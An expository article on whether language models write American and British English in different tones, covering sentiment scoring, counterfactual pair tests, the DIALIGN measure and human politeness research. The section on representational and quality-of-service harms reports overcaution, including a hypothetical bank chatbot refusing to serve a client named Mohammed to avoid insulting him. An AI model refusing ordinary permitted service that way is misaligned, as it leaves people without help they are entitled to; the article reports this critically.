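# National and cultural differences in the tone of language model output, with American and British English as the main example

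## What it means to say that a model gives two countries different tones

A large language model is a computer program that writes text one small piece at a time, choosing each piece by how likely it is to follow the text so far. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. People use them across the world, but Nayeem and Rafiei found in *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* (2026) that the models write American English by default. A narrower question is whether their tone also varies by country. Tone is the attitude a text conveys, such as warmth, politeness, enthusiasm, irony or anger. American and British English are varieties of English, meaning national or regional forms with their own spelling, words, grammar and habits of use. They suit this question well because they overlap so much that a researcher can change the country while keeping most of a text the same. Researchers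 can also test the popular belief that Americans gush and the British understate.

Developers train a model in two broad stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large corpus, most of it from the web. This produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Given the first lines of an angry letter to a landlord, it will write more of the angry letter. Post-training is all the later training that turns the base model into an assistant. It usually begins with fine-tuning on example answers. Developers then use preference training, which takes pairs of answers to the same request and makes the model more likely to give answers like the one that a human annotator or another model preferred. Some developers add reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for correct solutions to problems with checkable answers.

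The phrase "the model" is ambiguous, because each training step can change how a model handles a national variety. In *Answering in the User's Variety*, Kou, Li and colleagues (2026) put 287 requests into American English and several other varieties and checked whether the replies moved towards the user's variety. On their scale, 1 means that the replies to the British and American versions differ in spelling as much as the requests do, and 0 means that they do not differ at all. The base version of OLMo-2-7B, an open model, scored 0.171. The score fell to 0.120 after fine-tuning on example answers and to 0.058 after preference training, and was 0.060 after reinforcement learning. Spelling is very different from warmth or irony, but these results show that a finding about a base model may not hold for the assistant trained from it.

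Users can also use a persona prompt, which tells a model to answer as a given kind of person, to shift its output without any training. In *From Anger to Joy*, Kamruzzaman, Al Monsur and colleagues (2025) began their prompt with "Adopt the identity of a person from USA" and asked for the main emotion after a big fight with one's parents. Google's Gemma2 model answered "Anger" for the USA and "Sadness" when the prompt named Zambia instead.

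### Four claims

Someone who says that a model gives Britain and America different tones may be making any of four claims, and evidence for one is weak evidence for the others.

One claim is about writing, and a researcher can test it by asking a model for a letter of condolence in British English, asking again for American English, and comparing the two. The result depends on which features are compared. Nayeem and Rafiei's measure covers spelling, vocabulary, grammar and phrasing, but a letter can pass as British on all of those and still be as effusive as the American one.

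Another concerns reading, where the model rates how pleased, polite or angry people are from what they write. A hotel guest who writes "not bad at all, actually" may be delighted. A model could produce that kind of understatement on request but still rate it as lukewarm when someone else writes it, so skill at writing in a tone does not guarantee skill at recognizing it.

A model may also describe or judge British and American people differently. A tester can check for this by keeping the variety of English constant and changing a nationality label, a statement of the country that a text, writer or person comes from. For example, the tester might ask the model for a character reference for "a British applicant" and then for "an American applicant".

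The remaining claim is that a model answers users from different countries in different tones. A person who writes "colour" or mentions a flat in Leeds may get a cooler or more formal answer than one who writes "color" and mentions an apartment in Denver. Kou and colleagues' spelling result concerns this claim. *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT* (Fleisig, Smith and colleagues, 2024) reports an older experiment on it, in which native speakers rated replies to messages in their own variety on nine five-point scales. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI has long since replaced, ratings of replies to standard American and standard British writers differed noticeably only on formality and demeaning content. They were within 0.25 points of each other on the other scales, including warmth and friendliness.

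A model can portray two nationalities differently without treating users from those countries differently. If a model reports more embarrassment with a British persona than with an American one, we learn something about how it portrays British people, but not whether it is less friendly to a user in Leeds.

### Scoring tone

To compare tone across thousands of texts, researchers usually use a sentiment score, a number that a program or annotator gives each text for how positive or negative it is. The score is easy to produce and works on any text, but it doesn't measure the attitude towards the people described. *The Woman Worked as a Babysitter* (Sheng, Chang and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a sentence about someone who was known for his kindness and had died alone. The sentiment is negative, but the sentence presents the man favourably. The paper proposes a separate measure,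 "regard", for the attitude towards the person, and annotators labelled the same texts for both sentiment and regard. In sentences about how people are thought of, the two sets of labels agreed closely (a rank correlation of 0.95, where 1 is perfect agreement). In sentences about people's jobs the correlation fell to 0.70, and an automatic sentiment program's correlation with the regard labels was only 0.54. A positive-to-negative scale is even less able to capture politeness and irony, and a gracious refusal may get the same score as a rude one.

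A second problem is that the scoring program may work differently on different kinds of text. Żatuchin (2026), in *Query Language Sensitivity in Automated Sentiment Scores of LLM Responses*, collected 12,933 chatbot answers about 20 brands in eight languages. A sentiment classifier marked 36.48% of the English answers as negative, but only 0.68% of the answers in the other seven languages. The classifier had learned sentiment from tweets in several languages, including English but none of the other seven, and Żatuchin concludes that the data cannot distinguish harsher English answers from a classifier that works unevenly across languages. Human labels on a sample of answers in each language could have settled the question.

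American and British English are far closer than English and Estonian, so the instrument alone is unlikely to produce a gap that large, though a smaller one is quite possible. *Language-Specific Sentiment Polarity Biases in Encoder and Large Language Model Classification* (2026) compared classifiers on 500 French and 500 Japanese Amazon reviews, and the older type of classifier missed negative Japanese reviews in which the criticism was indirect. The British also have a reputation for indirect criticism. The study did not include British reviews, but anyone who scores British text with an off-the-shelf program should first check whether it misses such criticism.

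### Counterfactual pairs

If an American letter scores higher than a British one, the reason may be that the two letters are about different things. The standard remedy is to use a counterfactual pair, which is two inputs that are identical except for the feature being tested. Any difference in the output beyond random variation must then come from that feature. Huang, Zhang and colleagues used this method to test country names, occupations and personal names in *Reducing Sentiment Bias in Language Models via Counterfactual Evaluation* (2019). They had a model complete the same opening many times with each country, occupation or name, and scored every completion.

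In an invented example, a researcher writes 1,000 openings such as "My British neighbour stopped by last night and", copies each with "American" in place of "British", and has a model finish all 2,000. A program scores each ending from 0 (very negative) to 1 (very positive). In the first pair, the British ending scores 0.55 and the American one 0.80. In the second, the British ending scores higher, at 0.70 against 0.52. Across all 1,000 pairs, the American endings average 0.62 and the British endings 0.60. The mean difference is therefore 0.02, while the differences for individual pairs have a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 0.20, ten times as large.

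The standard error, which measures how far the mean is likely to be off by chance, is 0.20 divided by the square root of 1,000, or about 0.006. The observed difference of 0.02 is more than three times that. If nationality made no difference, chance would produce a gap this large in only about two of every thousand such experiments, so the result is statistically significant by the usual standards. The difference is still tiny. If the differences follow a bell curve, the American ending scores higher than its British counterpart in about 54 pairs out of 100, where 50 would mean no effect, and a reader could not reliably tell from a single ending which country was in the prompt. For the same model, a difference of 0.02 would not have been significant with 100 pairs and would have been overwhelmingly significant with 10,000. Because significance depends on how many pairs the researcher uses,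 any report should state the size of the difference separately.

The gaps found in real tests are often small. In *Examining Gender and Race Bias in Two Hundred Sentiment Analysis Systems*, Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2018) tested 219 programs and found that several showed statistically significant bias, giving slightly higher scores for one race or gender. Small gaps can still matter when a system ranks thousands of people and applies a sharp cut-off.

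Averages can also hide a difference. Suppose, again by invention, that every British ending scores 0.5, while half the American endings score 0.2 and half 0.8. The means are equal, yet one country gets blandness and the other gets drama. Huang and colleagues therefore compared whole distributions. For every possible cut-off *t* between 0 and 1, one takes the share of endings above it for each group, and then averages the gap between the shares:

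distance = average over *t* of | P(British score > *t*) − P(American score > *t*) |

Statisticians call this the Wasserstein-1 distance, which is 0.3 in the invented example. Huang and colleagues measured a distance of 0.13 between GPT-2's continuations about a friend who is a baker and its less positive continuations about a friend who is an accountant.

A pair test also needs to compare the two countries with each other, rather than each with the original text. Barriere and Cifuentes (2024), in *A Study of Nationality Bias in Names and Perplexity*, replaced the personal names in 8,891 English tweets with common names from various countries. A widely used sentiment classifier labelled 5.4% more tweets negative with British names than in the original set, and 5.0% more with American names. Every other country's names also raised the number, probably because swapped names make a tweet slightly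 unnatural, so the British increase alone does not show a prejudice against the British. The difference between British and American names is close to zero. By contrast, Moroccan names raised the number of tweets that a companion classifier labelled angry by 60.3%, compared with 4.0% for American names and 2.7% for British ones.

Swapping the variety of English is harder than swapping a label or a name, because a translated sentence may not mean quite the same thing. For example, "quite good" is warmer praise in American English than in British English. Yang (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, checked for such changes with a program that rates similarity of meaning. Rule-generated versions of the same text in five non-standard or non-American varieties scored above 0.98 out of 1 against standard American English. Yang did not include British English, and a check on overall meaning would probably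 miss a shift in warmth.

Even with sound pairs, the choice of method affects the result. *Are Bias Evaluation Methods Biased?* (Berrayana, Rooney and colleagues, 2025) ranked five models for nationality bias using three methods. One small Llama model came last on a question-answering test, second when another model judged its replies, and third on counterfactual sentiment. It came last on the first test partly because it declined to answer some questions, which the test counted as errors. For example, one question described a British friend who had been rude at a party and an Iranian friend who had not, and the model declined to say who was a rude guest.

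### Three explanations for a difference

If a careful test finds that a model's British texts are cooler in tone than its American ones, the model may be imitating a real difference in how British and American people write. Checking this requires a human baseline, which is the same measure taken on text or answers from real people in both countries. A model may also show a larger gap than people do, which researchers call amplification.

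The mix of training text is another possible source. A model learns about the British only from documents, and some people and genres produce far more of them than others. If a corpus held mostly newspapers from Britain and mostly product reviews from America, the model would pick up a national difference in tone that was really a difference between news and reviews. Developers' filters also shape the mix. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues note in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) that a common kind of filter that keeps web pages resembling Wikipedia mainly preserves standard American English in a neutral, semi-formal register.

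Training text also contains stereotypes about nations, many of them written by outsiders. A stereotype may be true on average, false, or true in direction but exaggerated. The claim that the British are reserved is no more likely to be true because it is common in the training text or because a model repeats it. Even an accurate average can mislead when a model applies it to every individual.

The third explanation is post-training choices. The people who decide which answers count as good are often a small or unusual group. Ziems and colleagues cite a safety dataset from Peking University, judged by 28 in-house annotators, and OpenAssistant, a volunteer project whose contributors were 89.1% male with a median age of 26. If such a group likes cheerful answers, the assistant will be cheerful, whatever the habits of the country it is writing for. Comparing the base model with the finished assistant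 can reveal this kind of effect.

These explanations can all be true at once. Kou and colleagues found that the base model of OLMo-2-7B already matched British spelling more than it matched African American grammar, and that post-training then made it match both less. Yang, who worked mostly on African American English, found disparities at every stage of training.

### Harm by portrayal and harm by worse service

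A difference in tone does not necessarily hurt anyone, but it can do so in different ways. *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (Shelby, Rismani and colleagues, 2022), a review of 172 articles and frameworks, distinguishes representational harms from quality-of-service harms, among other types. A system causes representational harm when it spreads a demeaning or stereotyped picture of a group, which can hurt members of that group even if they never use the system. Kamruzzaman and colleagues have this in mind when they object that models assign shame disproportionately to people from Asia-Pacific countries. A system causes quality-of-service harm when it works less well for some of its users.

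For Britons and Americans, both harms look mild. Shelby and colleagues tie harm by portrayal to beliefs that sustain unjust hierarchies between groups, and it is doubtful that the stereotype of the cold Englishman does this. Fleisig and colleagues' near-equal ratings suggest that the harm in service is also mild, although British users had slightly more work to do. Distinctively British spelling appeared in 45% of the British messages but only about 5% of the replies, so anyone who wanted to use the text in Britain had to correct it. Speakers of the eight other varieties in that experiment, including Indian, Nigerian and Jamaican English, rated the replies on average 15% more condescending and 9% worse at understanding the message.

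Reducing offensive portrayals can make a model's service more unequal. *From Representational Harms to Quality-of-Service Harms* (2024), a study of Meta's Llama 2, found that safety measures against such portrayals reduced its helpfulness more for some demographic groups than for others. It gives the hypothetical case of a bank's chatbot that refuses to deal with a client named Mohammed to avoid any risk of insulting him.

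## American English as the default in training data and output

A model that writes American English by default may pick up an American tone along with the spelling. Nayeem and Rafiei produced the most detailed account of this default, though they did not test tone directly. They compared American with British English in training data, in the way models encode and predict words, and in the answers models write.

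### The word pairs and the DIALIGN score

Their simpler tool is a list of 1,813 pairs, each with one American form and one British form. Of these, 1,538 are spelling pairs, such as "traveler" and "traveller", and 275 are different words for the same thing, such as "flashlight" and "torch". A pair's American share in a body of text is the number of times the American form appears divided by the number of times either form appears.

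A word list misses differences in phrasing. The British say "at the weekend" and "the team are winning", where Americans say "on the weekend" and "the team is winning", but none of these words is distinctive by itself. Nayeem and Rafiei therefore built a second tool, DIALIGN, which compares the phrasing of a text with that of American and British books, using data from Google Books Ngram, a database of how often word sequences occur in scanned books. *Syntactic Annotations for the Google Books Ngram Corpus* (Lin, Michel and colleagues, 2012) puts the database's coverage at 6% of all books ever published.

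The calculation has five steps:

1. Cut the text into every sequence of two, three, four or five consecutive words. A text of *N* words, if it has at least five, gives 4*N* − 10 sequences, so a 50-word answer gives 190.
2. Discard any sequence that contains the name of a person, place or organization, or that consists only of very common words, such as "on the".
3. Look up how frequent each remaining sequence is in American books (*A*) and in British books (*B*), averaged over the years 1950 to 2022. Discard it if either frequency is zero. Otherwise take the log ratio, log₂(*A*/*B*), which is positive for a sequence more common in American books and grows by 1 each time the ratio doubles.
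4. Multiply the size of the log ratio by a weight, |*A* − *B*| / (*A* + *B*), which is close to 0 when the two frequencies are similar and close to 1 when they are far apart. If the sequence contains a word from the list of pairs, multiply by a further 1.5.
5. Add up the American points and the British points separately, and divide each by the total. The larger share decides the label.

The phrase "travelling on the weekend" has a British spelling and an American preposition. The frequencies below are invented and given per 100 million words.

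| Sequence | American books | British books | Log ratio | Weight | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| travelling on | 10 | 40 | −2 | 0.60 × 1.5 = 0.90 | 1.80 British |
| travelling on the | 4 | 16 | −2 | 0.60 × 1.5 = 0.90 | 1.80 British |
| the weekend | 300 | 300 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| on the weekend | 80 | 10 | +3 | 0.78 | 2.33 American |

"On the" drops out because both words are very common. We can suppose that the four-word phrase never occurs in the American books, so it drops out too. The British total is 3.60 and the American total is 2.33, so the British share is 3.60 / 5.93, or 0.61, and DIALIGN labels the phrase British. Without the extra 1.5 for listed words, the British share would have been only 0.51.

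"Travelling" earned points twice in this example, and in the middle of a longer sentence it would appear in as many as 14 overlapping sequences, so a couple of distinctive spellings can decide the label of a short text. DIALIGN also has no neutral label, so even a paragraph that could have come from either country is labelled American or British on whatever slight evidence it contains. When Nayeem and Rafiei report that 79% of a model's answers are American, they mean that 79% of the answers leaned American, by a little or a lot, not that 79% of the wording was American.

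### The American share of training text

Nayeem and Rafiei first applied both tools to six public corpora that developers use for pretraining. American forms made up the majority in all six. Among the spelling pairs, the American share ranged from 73% in Wikipedia to 87% in BookCorpus, a collection of unpublished novels, with three web and mixed collections at 76% or 77%. Among the vocabulary pairs, the share was lower, at 61% to 75%. They could run DIALIGN only on samples, because each sequence needs a lookup, and it labelled between 72% and 80% of the sampled documents American.

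Whether this counts as over-representation depends on the baseline. The paper tests against an even split, but the United States has about five times as many people as the United Kingdom. If every American and every Briton wrote the same amount, 83% of the text would be American, which is more than most of these corpora contain. But schools and governments in India, Nigeria, Australia and many other countries follow British conventions, and counting their writers would make the American share look too high again. The choice of baseline doesn't change the training data, which has about three American spellings for each British one.

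Word counts contain some error because British and American writers share some of the words and spellings being counted. "Program" is the normal British spelling for software, and some British publishers prefer "organize" to "organise", so some of the forms counted as American come from British writers. Some uses of "lift", which is counted as British, come from Americans, who use the word in senses other than "elevator". Nayeem and Rafiei removed ambiguous words that would have materially changed the result. DIALIGN, which takes context into account, gives similar shares, so ambiguity probably does not explain much of the imbalance.

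They then counted the word pairs in 21 public datasets for post-training. These contain 11.6 million samples and 28.9 million occurrences of a listed form, of which 76.17% were American. Every dataset had an American majority, but the share varied by type:

| Type of post-training data | American share |
|---|---|
| Mixtures of language tasks | 71.77% |
| Example answers to instructions | 75.95% |
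| Preference data | 80.47% |
| Chat examples | 84.35% |
| Safety preference data | 86.86% |

Safety preference data, which consists of answers with a judgement about which is safer, supplied fewer than 1% of the occurrences, so it barely affects the overall figure. The count does not show that safety training makes models more American. If the preferred and rejected answers in each pair are equally American, preference training does not directly push the model towards American English, however high the total. Testing for such a push would require comparing the American share of the preferred answers with that of the rejected ones.

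Differences between the datasets suggest that training on model output could reinforce the American default. The American share was lowest, at 65.29%, in Dolly, which employees of the software company Databricks wrote by hand, and highest, at 89.72%, in a WizardLM dataset, much of which a language model wrote. If models write American English by default and developers train new models on that output, the new training data will contain even more American English. Two datasets are too few to establish this, and they differ in other ways. The audit also covers only public data, while companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic keep most of their post-training data private.

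### How models encode and predict British forms

Before a model processes text, a tokenizer splits it into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. Designers usually build a tokenizer's vocabulary from frequent strings of letters, so common words tend to stay whole and rarer ones get split. Nayeem and Rafiei computed the average number of tokens per word for the American and British halves of their list. Falcon3, a model from the United Arab Emirates, averaged 2.44 tokens for the American spellings and 2.56 for the British ones, a gap of about 5%. For the vocabulary pairs, it averaged 2.03 for the American words and 2.41 for the British ones, a gap of almost 19% and the largest they found. The Italian model Velvet was the only one that used fewer tokens for British spellings, and the difference was slight and not statistically significant.

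These gaps have a small practical effect because most words in an English paragraph are the same in both varieties. StableLM, from the British company Stability AI, splits all 3,626 forms on the list the same way as OpenAI's GPT-4, which Nayeem and Rafiei traced to a reused vocabulary. A model built in Britain can thus have an American tokenizer, so a developer's location doesn't reliably indicate which variety of English its model's components handle best.

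We can learn more about the model itself from surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave a token. Less expected tokens have higher surprisal. Nayeem and Rafiei wrote pairs of sentences such as "The word is color" and "The word is colour" and compared the average surprisal per token. For their strictest test, they kept only spelling pairs where both sentences had the same number of tokens, so that a longer encoding could not explain a difference. They ran this test on ten checkpoints (saved versions of models), one base and one post-trained from each of five model families.

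| Model family | Extra cost per token of British spelling, base model | Same, after post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.189 | 0.264 |
| StableLM | 0.210 | 0.400 |
| Ministral | 0.213 | 0.234 |
| Gemma | 0.226 | 0.340 |
| Falcon3 | 0.303 | 0.420 |

In every pair, the British sentence was harder for all ten checkpoints to process. This isn't because the models confuse British spellings with typing errors. Nayeem and Rafiei compared the models' internal representations and found that the British and American versions of a sentence were more alike (0.989, where 1 is identical) than an American sentence and a copy with altered characters (0.928).

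A difference of 0.189 per token is easier to interpret as odds. Over a seven-token sentence, it adds up to 1.32, which makes the American version e^1.32, or about 3.7, times as probable as the British one. American spellings outnumbered British ones by roughly 3 to 1 in the web corpora, so the Llama base model's preference is about what one would expect from a model that had simply learned the proportions in its training text. After post-training, the same calculation gives odds of about 6 to 1. The comparison is rough because the test sentences vary in length and Meta has not published Llama's training text.

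The gap grew in all five families, by about 10% in Ministral and 90% in StableLM. This fits with Kou and colleagues' finding that OLMo-2-7B adapted its spelling less as it went through post-training. One explanation is that the post-training data is full of American forms. Another is that post-training often makes a model's most likely outputs even more likely, which would widen the gap even if the new data were balanced. Nayeem and Rafiei compared finished checkpoints that differ in many ways, and say that separating the causes would take controlled retraining, for example on rebalanced data. Researchers disagree more widely about which training stage gives models their national leanings.

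The test sentences also contain no clue to where the writer comes from. The experiment therefore measures which variety is more probable for a model without context, which is the relevant measure of a default. A low probability for a British spelling in an isolated sentence does not mean that the model will continue a British text poorly. After three pages of a British novel, "colour" might well be the more probable spelling.

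### What the models write

In the last stage, Nayeem and Rafiei asked ten models 600 questions, half of them formal questions from Google searches and half informal ones from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. They removed any question containing a word from their list, so that the question itself would not suggest a variety. Each model answered every question twice in about 50 words, once when told to answer in "English" and once when told to answer in "British English (en-GB)". The table gives the percentage of answers that DIALIGN labelled American.

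| Model | Formal, "English" | Formal, "British English" | Informal, "English" | Informal, "British English" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 79.00 | 45.33 | 77.00 | 34.67 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 76.00 | 51.00 | 75.33 | 42.33 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 75.67 | 42.33 | 73.33 | 37.67 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 74.67 | 47.33 | 69.00 | 30.00 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 69.33 | 45.67 | 68.33 | 38.00 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 74.67 | 41.67 | 73.33 | 40.47 |
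| Mistral Small 24B | 73.67 | 48.00 | 72.33 | 38.67 |
| StableLM 2 1.6B | 74.00 | 69.67 | 73.33 | 67.00 |
| Velvet 2B | 72.91 | 69.33 | 71.00 | 67.67 |
| Falcon3 7B | 73.67 | 66.00 | 66.00 | 63.33 |

These are older models, and the major developers have since replaced theirs several times. The results show that the default existed across the industry, but they are not evidence of how well current models follow a request for British English.

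When asked simply for English, every model leaned American in about two thirds to four fifths of its answers. That is close to the American share of the training text, but the similarity does not prove that one caused the other. The result agrees with Fleisig and colleagues, who found that ChatGPT usually answered British spelling with American spelling. The differences between models are mostly too small to interpret, because with 300 questions a figure near 75% can vary by about five points either way by chance. The developer's country made hardly any difference. On formal questions, the five American models averaged 74.9% and the five others 73.8%.

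Asking for British English had a large effect on the seven bigger models. GPT-4o's American share on formal questions fell from 79.00% to 45.33%, and the shift was larger on informal questions. The three smallest models barely changed. StableLM also averaged 83 words on the formal questions when asked for exactly 50, so its failure may have more to do with following instructions in general than with British English.

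If the DIALIGN labels are right, a British user who asked the bigger models for British English would still have received American-leaning answers to between 30% and 51% of questions.

### How far the labels can be trusted

Nayeem and Rafiei tested DIALIGN on 1,500 short news passages, half from the US news section of HuffPost and half from the BBC's coverage of England. It identified the source correctly 93.18% of the time. Accuracy was still 91.31% without the weighting or the bonus for listed words. Restricting the book frequencies to the years since 2000 made almost no difference.

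For the results above, the important error is British text that DIALIGN labels American. Its rate can be calculated from the published precision (90.67%) and recall (96.25%), but the answer depends on which variety is the target class. Recall is the share of the target class that a test finds, and precision is the share of its positive labels that are correct. If American is the target class, DIALIGN correctly labels 96.25 of every 100 HuffPost passages as American. Those make up 90.67% of all the American labels, so the total is 106.2, and the other 9.9 must be BBC passages. DIALIGN would then label about 9.9% of BBC text as American. If British is the target class, the error rate is 3.75%, the share of BBC passages that DIALIGN misses.

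Either figure is far below the 30% to 51% for the bigger models under a British instruction. We can also adjust the model results for the errors in both directions:

adjusted share = (observed share − *e*) / (*h* − *e*)

Here *e* is the rate at which DIALIGN labels British text as American, and *h* is the rate at which it labels American text as American. GPT-4o's 45.33% becomes 41% with the first set of error rates and 48% with the second. The correction makes little difference if DIALIGN makes errors about as often on chatbot answers as on news.

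That assumption is doubtful because the two halves of the benchmark differ in outlet and topic as well as in variety. A BBC story about England is likely to mention councillors, MPs or pounds, and a HuffPost story about the United States may mention sheriffs and lawmakers. DIALIGN discards names but keeps words like these, which make the passages easier to tell apart. An explanation of why the sky is blue contains no such words, so DIALIGN must rely on weaker signals, and its error rate could be much higher than 10%. Nayeem and Rafiei acknowledge that a benchmark with matched subject matter and independent labels would be a broader test.

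British people could easily provide the missing human baseline by answering the same 600 questions in 50 words each, with DIALIGN labelling their answers. If it labelled 10% of them American, the American English remaining in the models' answers would be real, but if it labelled 40% American, GPT-4o's answers would already be about as British as a British person's. The evidence for the shift between the two instructions is stronger, because the questions and scoring are the same for both and a constant error cannot produce a drop of more than 30 points.

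The reference books are another possible source of error. Google released versions of the Ngram data in 2009, 2012, 2019 and 2024, and notes that frequencies change as text recognition improves and as it adds books. Nayeem and Rafiei identify their American and British collections by the numbers 17 and 6. Anyone repeating the work should check that both belong to the same release, because otherwise some of the contrast could come from differences in scanning.

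### Wording and tone

A higher British score does not always mean that a text sounds more British to a reader. In *DiaLLM*, Painter, Srirag and colleagues (2026) trained three small open models to write Australian, Indian or Northern British English. Part of the training used a reward that rose as a program detected more grammatical and lexical features of the target variety. Human annotators and language models then judged answers from one of the three models, and the answers they judged most dialectal did not come from the training method that optimized this reward most aggressively. The study had only two human annotators per variety, and Northern British English ("summat were up wi' the courier") is much further from American than the standard British English that DIALIGN measures. Still, the result is a reason not to rely on a count of features alone.

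DIALIGN can detect tone only indirectly, when a tone comes with a characteristic phrase. For example, British English has "you needn't attend" where American English has "you don't need to attend", and "you're ready, aren't you?" where American English has "you're ready, right?". These differ slightly in formality and in how they address the listener. If British books use "rather good" or "I'm afraid not" more often than American ones, those phrases would also add to a British score. But DIALIGN counts them in the same total as "colour" and "car park", so a reader can't tell from the total which of them produced it.

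The questions also gave the models little opportunity to show tone, because Nayeem and Rafiei asked for a single paragraph of explanation, which did not require consoling, thanking, refusing or criticizing anyone. Their experiment produced about 12,000 answers, with each model answering the same questions under both instructions. The study did not collect ratings of tone, but British and American readers could rate the paired answers for warmth, formality and enthusiasm to test whether a request for British English changes anything beyond the wording.

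## American and British tone in people's writing and in models' imitations

Linguists have compared American and British English for decades, mostly by counting words and grammatical constructions, and their work provides part of a human baseline for tone. Their evidence is strong for some markers of politeness but weak for warmth, enthusiasm and understatement, which make up most of the popular stereotype.

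### "Please" in emails and on websites

*Routine politeness in American and British English requests* (Murphy and De Felice, 2019) compared 675 requests from a British company's emails with 675 from an American company's, including requests without the word "please", such as "Can you help?" The British requests contained "please" about twice as often. In *please find attached* (2015), a post on the blog Separated by a Common Language, Murphy reported that 84% of the British imperatives (sentences phrased as commands) contained "please", compared with 43% of the American ones.

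These figures make Americans look bossier partly because many of the British sentences weren't really requests. The British employees wrote "please find attached" or a close variant 20 times and the Americans twice, and nobody in either company wrote "find attached" without "please". Americans can convey the same thing with a statement such as "I've attached the report", where "please" wouldn't fit. Counting "please" also misses requests that are polite without it. Murphy describes asking a colleague, "could the online version be updated to this?" She had asked whether the change was possible so that the colleague could easily refuse, and she found that adding "please" would spoil the request.

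Murphy and De Felice conclude that "please" is a routine courtesy in British English but tends to mark an unequal relationship between writer and reader in American English. Murphy (2025), in *Separated by a common im/politeness marker*, cites an American experiment in which "please" was counterproductive in a small request to a stranger, and a companion experiment in which it worked much better when more was at stake. So if a model adds "please" to every small request, American readers may find it slightly pleading, even if it sounds normal to British readers.

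Two companies are a narrow basis for a claim about two nations, especially as the American emails came from Enron, which collapsed in 2001. But other researchers found the same ratio of two to one in recorded speech, and again when they asked people to write what they would say in an imagined situation. The ratio for requests is therefore fairly secure. It does not carry over to every kind of text, as the studies that Murphy reviews, together with her own, make clear:

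| Data | What the researchers counted | British to American |
|---|---|---|
| Workplace emails | Requests with "please" | About 2 to 1 |
| Spoken English | Every "please" | About 2 to 1 |
| Published writing, 1931–2006 | Every "please" used as a marker of politeness or rudeness | 1.2 to 1 |
| Websites, 2012 | Every "please" | 1.02 to 1 |
| Film dialogue, 2010s | Every "please" | American slightly higher |

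The website figure comes from Murphy's own study, which used about 386 million words from each country. To see why the totals were so close, she and her assistants classified 800 uses of "please" from each country. About 70% of the American uses and 58% of the British ones were in sentences that risked offending someone. These included sincere requests and advice, but also hostile commands to an opponent, such as "please learn to read", and "Oh, please" used to dismiss what someone had just claimed. The American sample had a third more of the hostile commands and more than twice as many of the dismissals. The British sample had more harmless instructions, such as "please click here".

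Murphy checked the classification by asking 2,618 British and American adults to rate examples from 1 (definitely polite) to 5 (definitely not polite). The dismissals averaged 3.84, the hostile commands 3.70 and everything else 1.80. She estimates that 10% to 15% of the writers on each country's websites come from elsewhere, which probably makes the countries look more alike than they are. If all those writers came from the other country in the comparison, the real gap would be 15 to 17 points instead of 12.

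A model could therefore use "please" as often as people in each country do and still get the tone wrong, by putting it in quarrels when imitating British writers and in website instructions when imitating American ones.

### Intensifiers and the word "no"

The stereotype of British understatement depends heavily on words like "quite" and "rather". According to a summary by Lancaster University (2017), *American and British English*, a study by its linguist Paul Baker of published writing from the 1930s to the present, found that "rather", "quite" and "really" were declining in both countries, though this doesn't show how much the countries differ now. The decline means that the date of a text matters. A model that has learned British English partly from old novels could use "rather" more than living British writers do, and comparing its output with those novels would not reveal the error.

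The same word can also convey a different attitude in each variety. *Minding your pleases and thank-yous in Britain and the US* (2016) describes Gail Jefferson's study of the short responses listeners give on telephone calls to negative statements such as "I didn't see her". In the British calls, 87% of these responses were themselves negative, usually "no". In the American calls, only 27% were, and the rest were sounds like "mm-hmm" or "yeah". British listeners used "no" only to show they had heard the statement, while Americans used it to express solidarity, as if to say "I'd have done the same", which people do less often than acknowledging what they heard.

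These findings are about speech, and letters contain no such responses. But a model that writes dialogue has to choose which responses to use, and a program that scores "no" as negative would rate the British dialogue as colder, although the speakers said "no" only to show they were listening.

### Whether national stereotypes are true

Good measurements of warmth are lacking, and common beliefs about the two countries may be a poor substitute. For *National Character Does Not Reflect Mean Personality Trait Levels in 49 Cultures*, Terracciano and colleagues (2005) asked 3,989 people to describe the typical member of their own culture. They compared these descriptions with the average personality of real members, measured by self-reports and by ratings from people who knew them. People within a culture agreed well about its typical member, but their descriptions did not match the measured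 averages.

People's agreement that the English are reserved is therefore poor evidence that they are. One objection is that personality questionnaires may hide real differences between countries. If people judge how reserved they are by comparing themselves with their neighbours, the average person in a very reserved country will report being about average. Ratings by acquaintances have the same weakness, because acquaintances usually live in the same country.

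A national stereotype that is wrong about people's personalities may still reflect how they use language. Canadians and Americans both believe that the typical Canadian and the typical American have very different personalities, although self-reports show no reliable difference. In *National Character Stereotypes Mirror Language Use*, Snefjella, Schmidtke and Kuperman (2018) used 40 million tweets to identify the words and emojis that most distinguished each country's tweets from the other's. They then asked people who did not know where these words and emojis came from what someone who used them would be like. The resulting personality profiles closely resembled the national stereotypes.

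This result restores some value to stereotypes in a study of tone, where how people write matters more than what they are like. It also suggests how a model could exaggerate them. The raters saw only the most distinctive words, but most of what Canadians and Americans tweet is the same. A model that has learned which words distinguish a country, and uses them in every sentence, will produce a caricature from accurate information. The study did not include Britain, so the result may not apply there.

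### How models continue British writing

*Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (Milička, Marklová and Cvrček, 2025) is the fullest comparison of models with British writers. The researchers used texts from BE21, a collection of contemporary British writing in many genres. They gave each model the first 500 words of each text to continue, then compared the continuation with what the human author wrote next.

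Their comparison uses six dimensions that the linguist Douglas Biber derived in 1988 from 67 features of vocabulary and grammar. The first dimension, for example, runs from involved writing, with many second-person pronouns and verbs like "assume" and "believe", to writing that is dense with information. Human authors also drift along these dimensions in the course of a text. The second parts of the British texts were on average 1.5 points more informational than the first. Milička and colleagues therefore divided each model's average error by a measure of this natural variation:

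score = average of (human continuation − model continuation) / standard error of (human continuation − human opening)

Most models' writing was more informational than the British authors', and it spelled out references where the authors relied on context. Base models were often the closest to human style. The base version of Llama 3.1 came closest, and its overall distance from the authors was about the same as the distance between the two parts of a human text. So a model given 500 words by a British author can sustain that author's style, at least on these dimensions.

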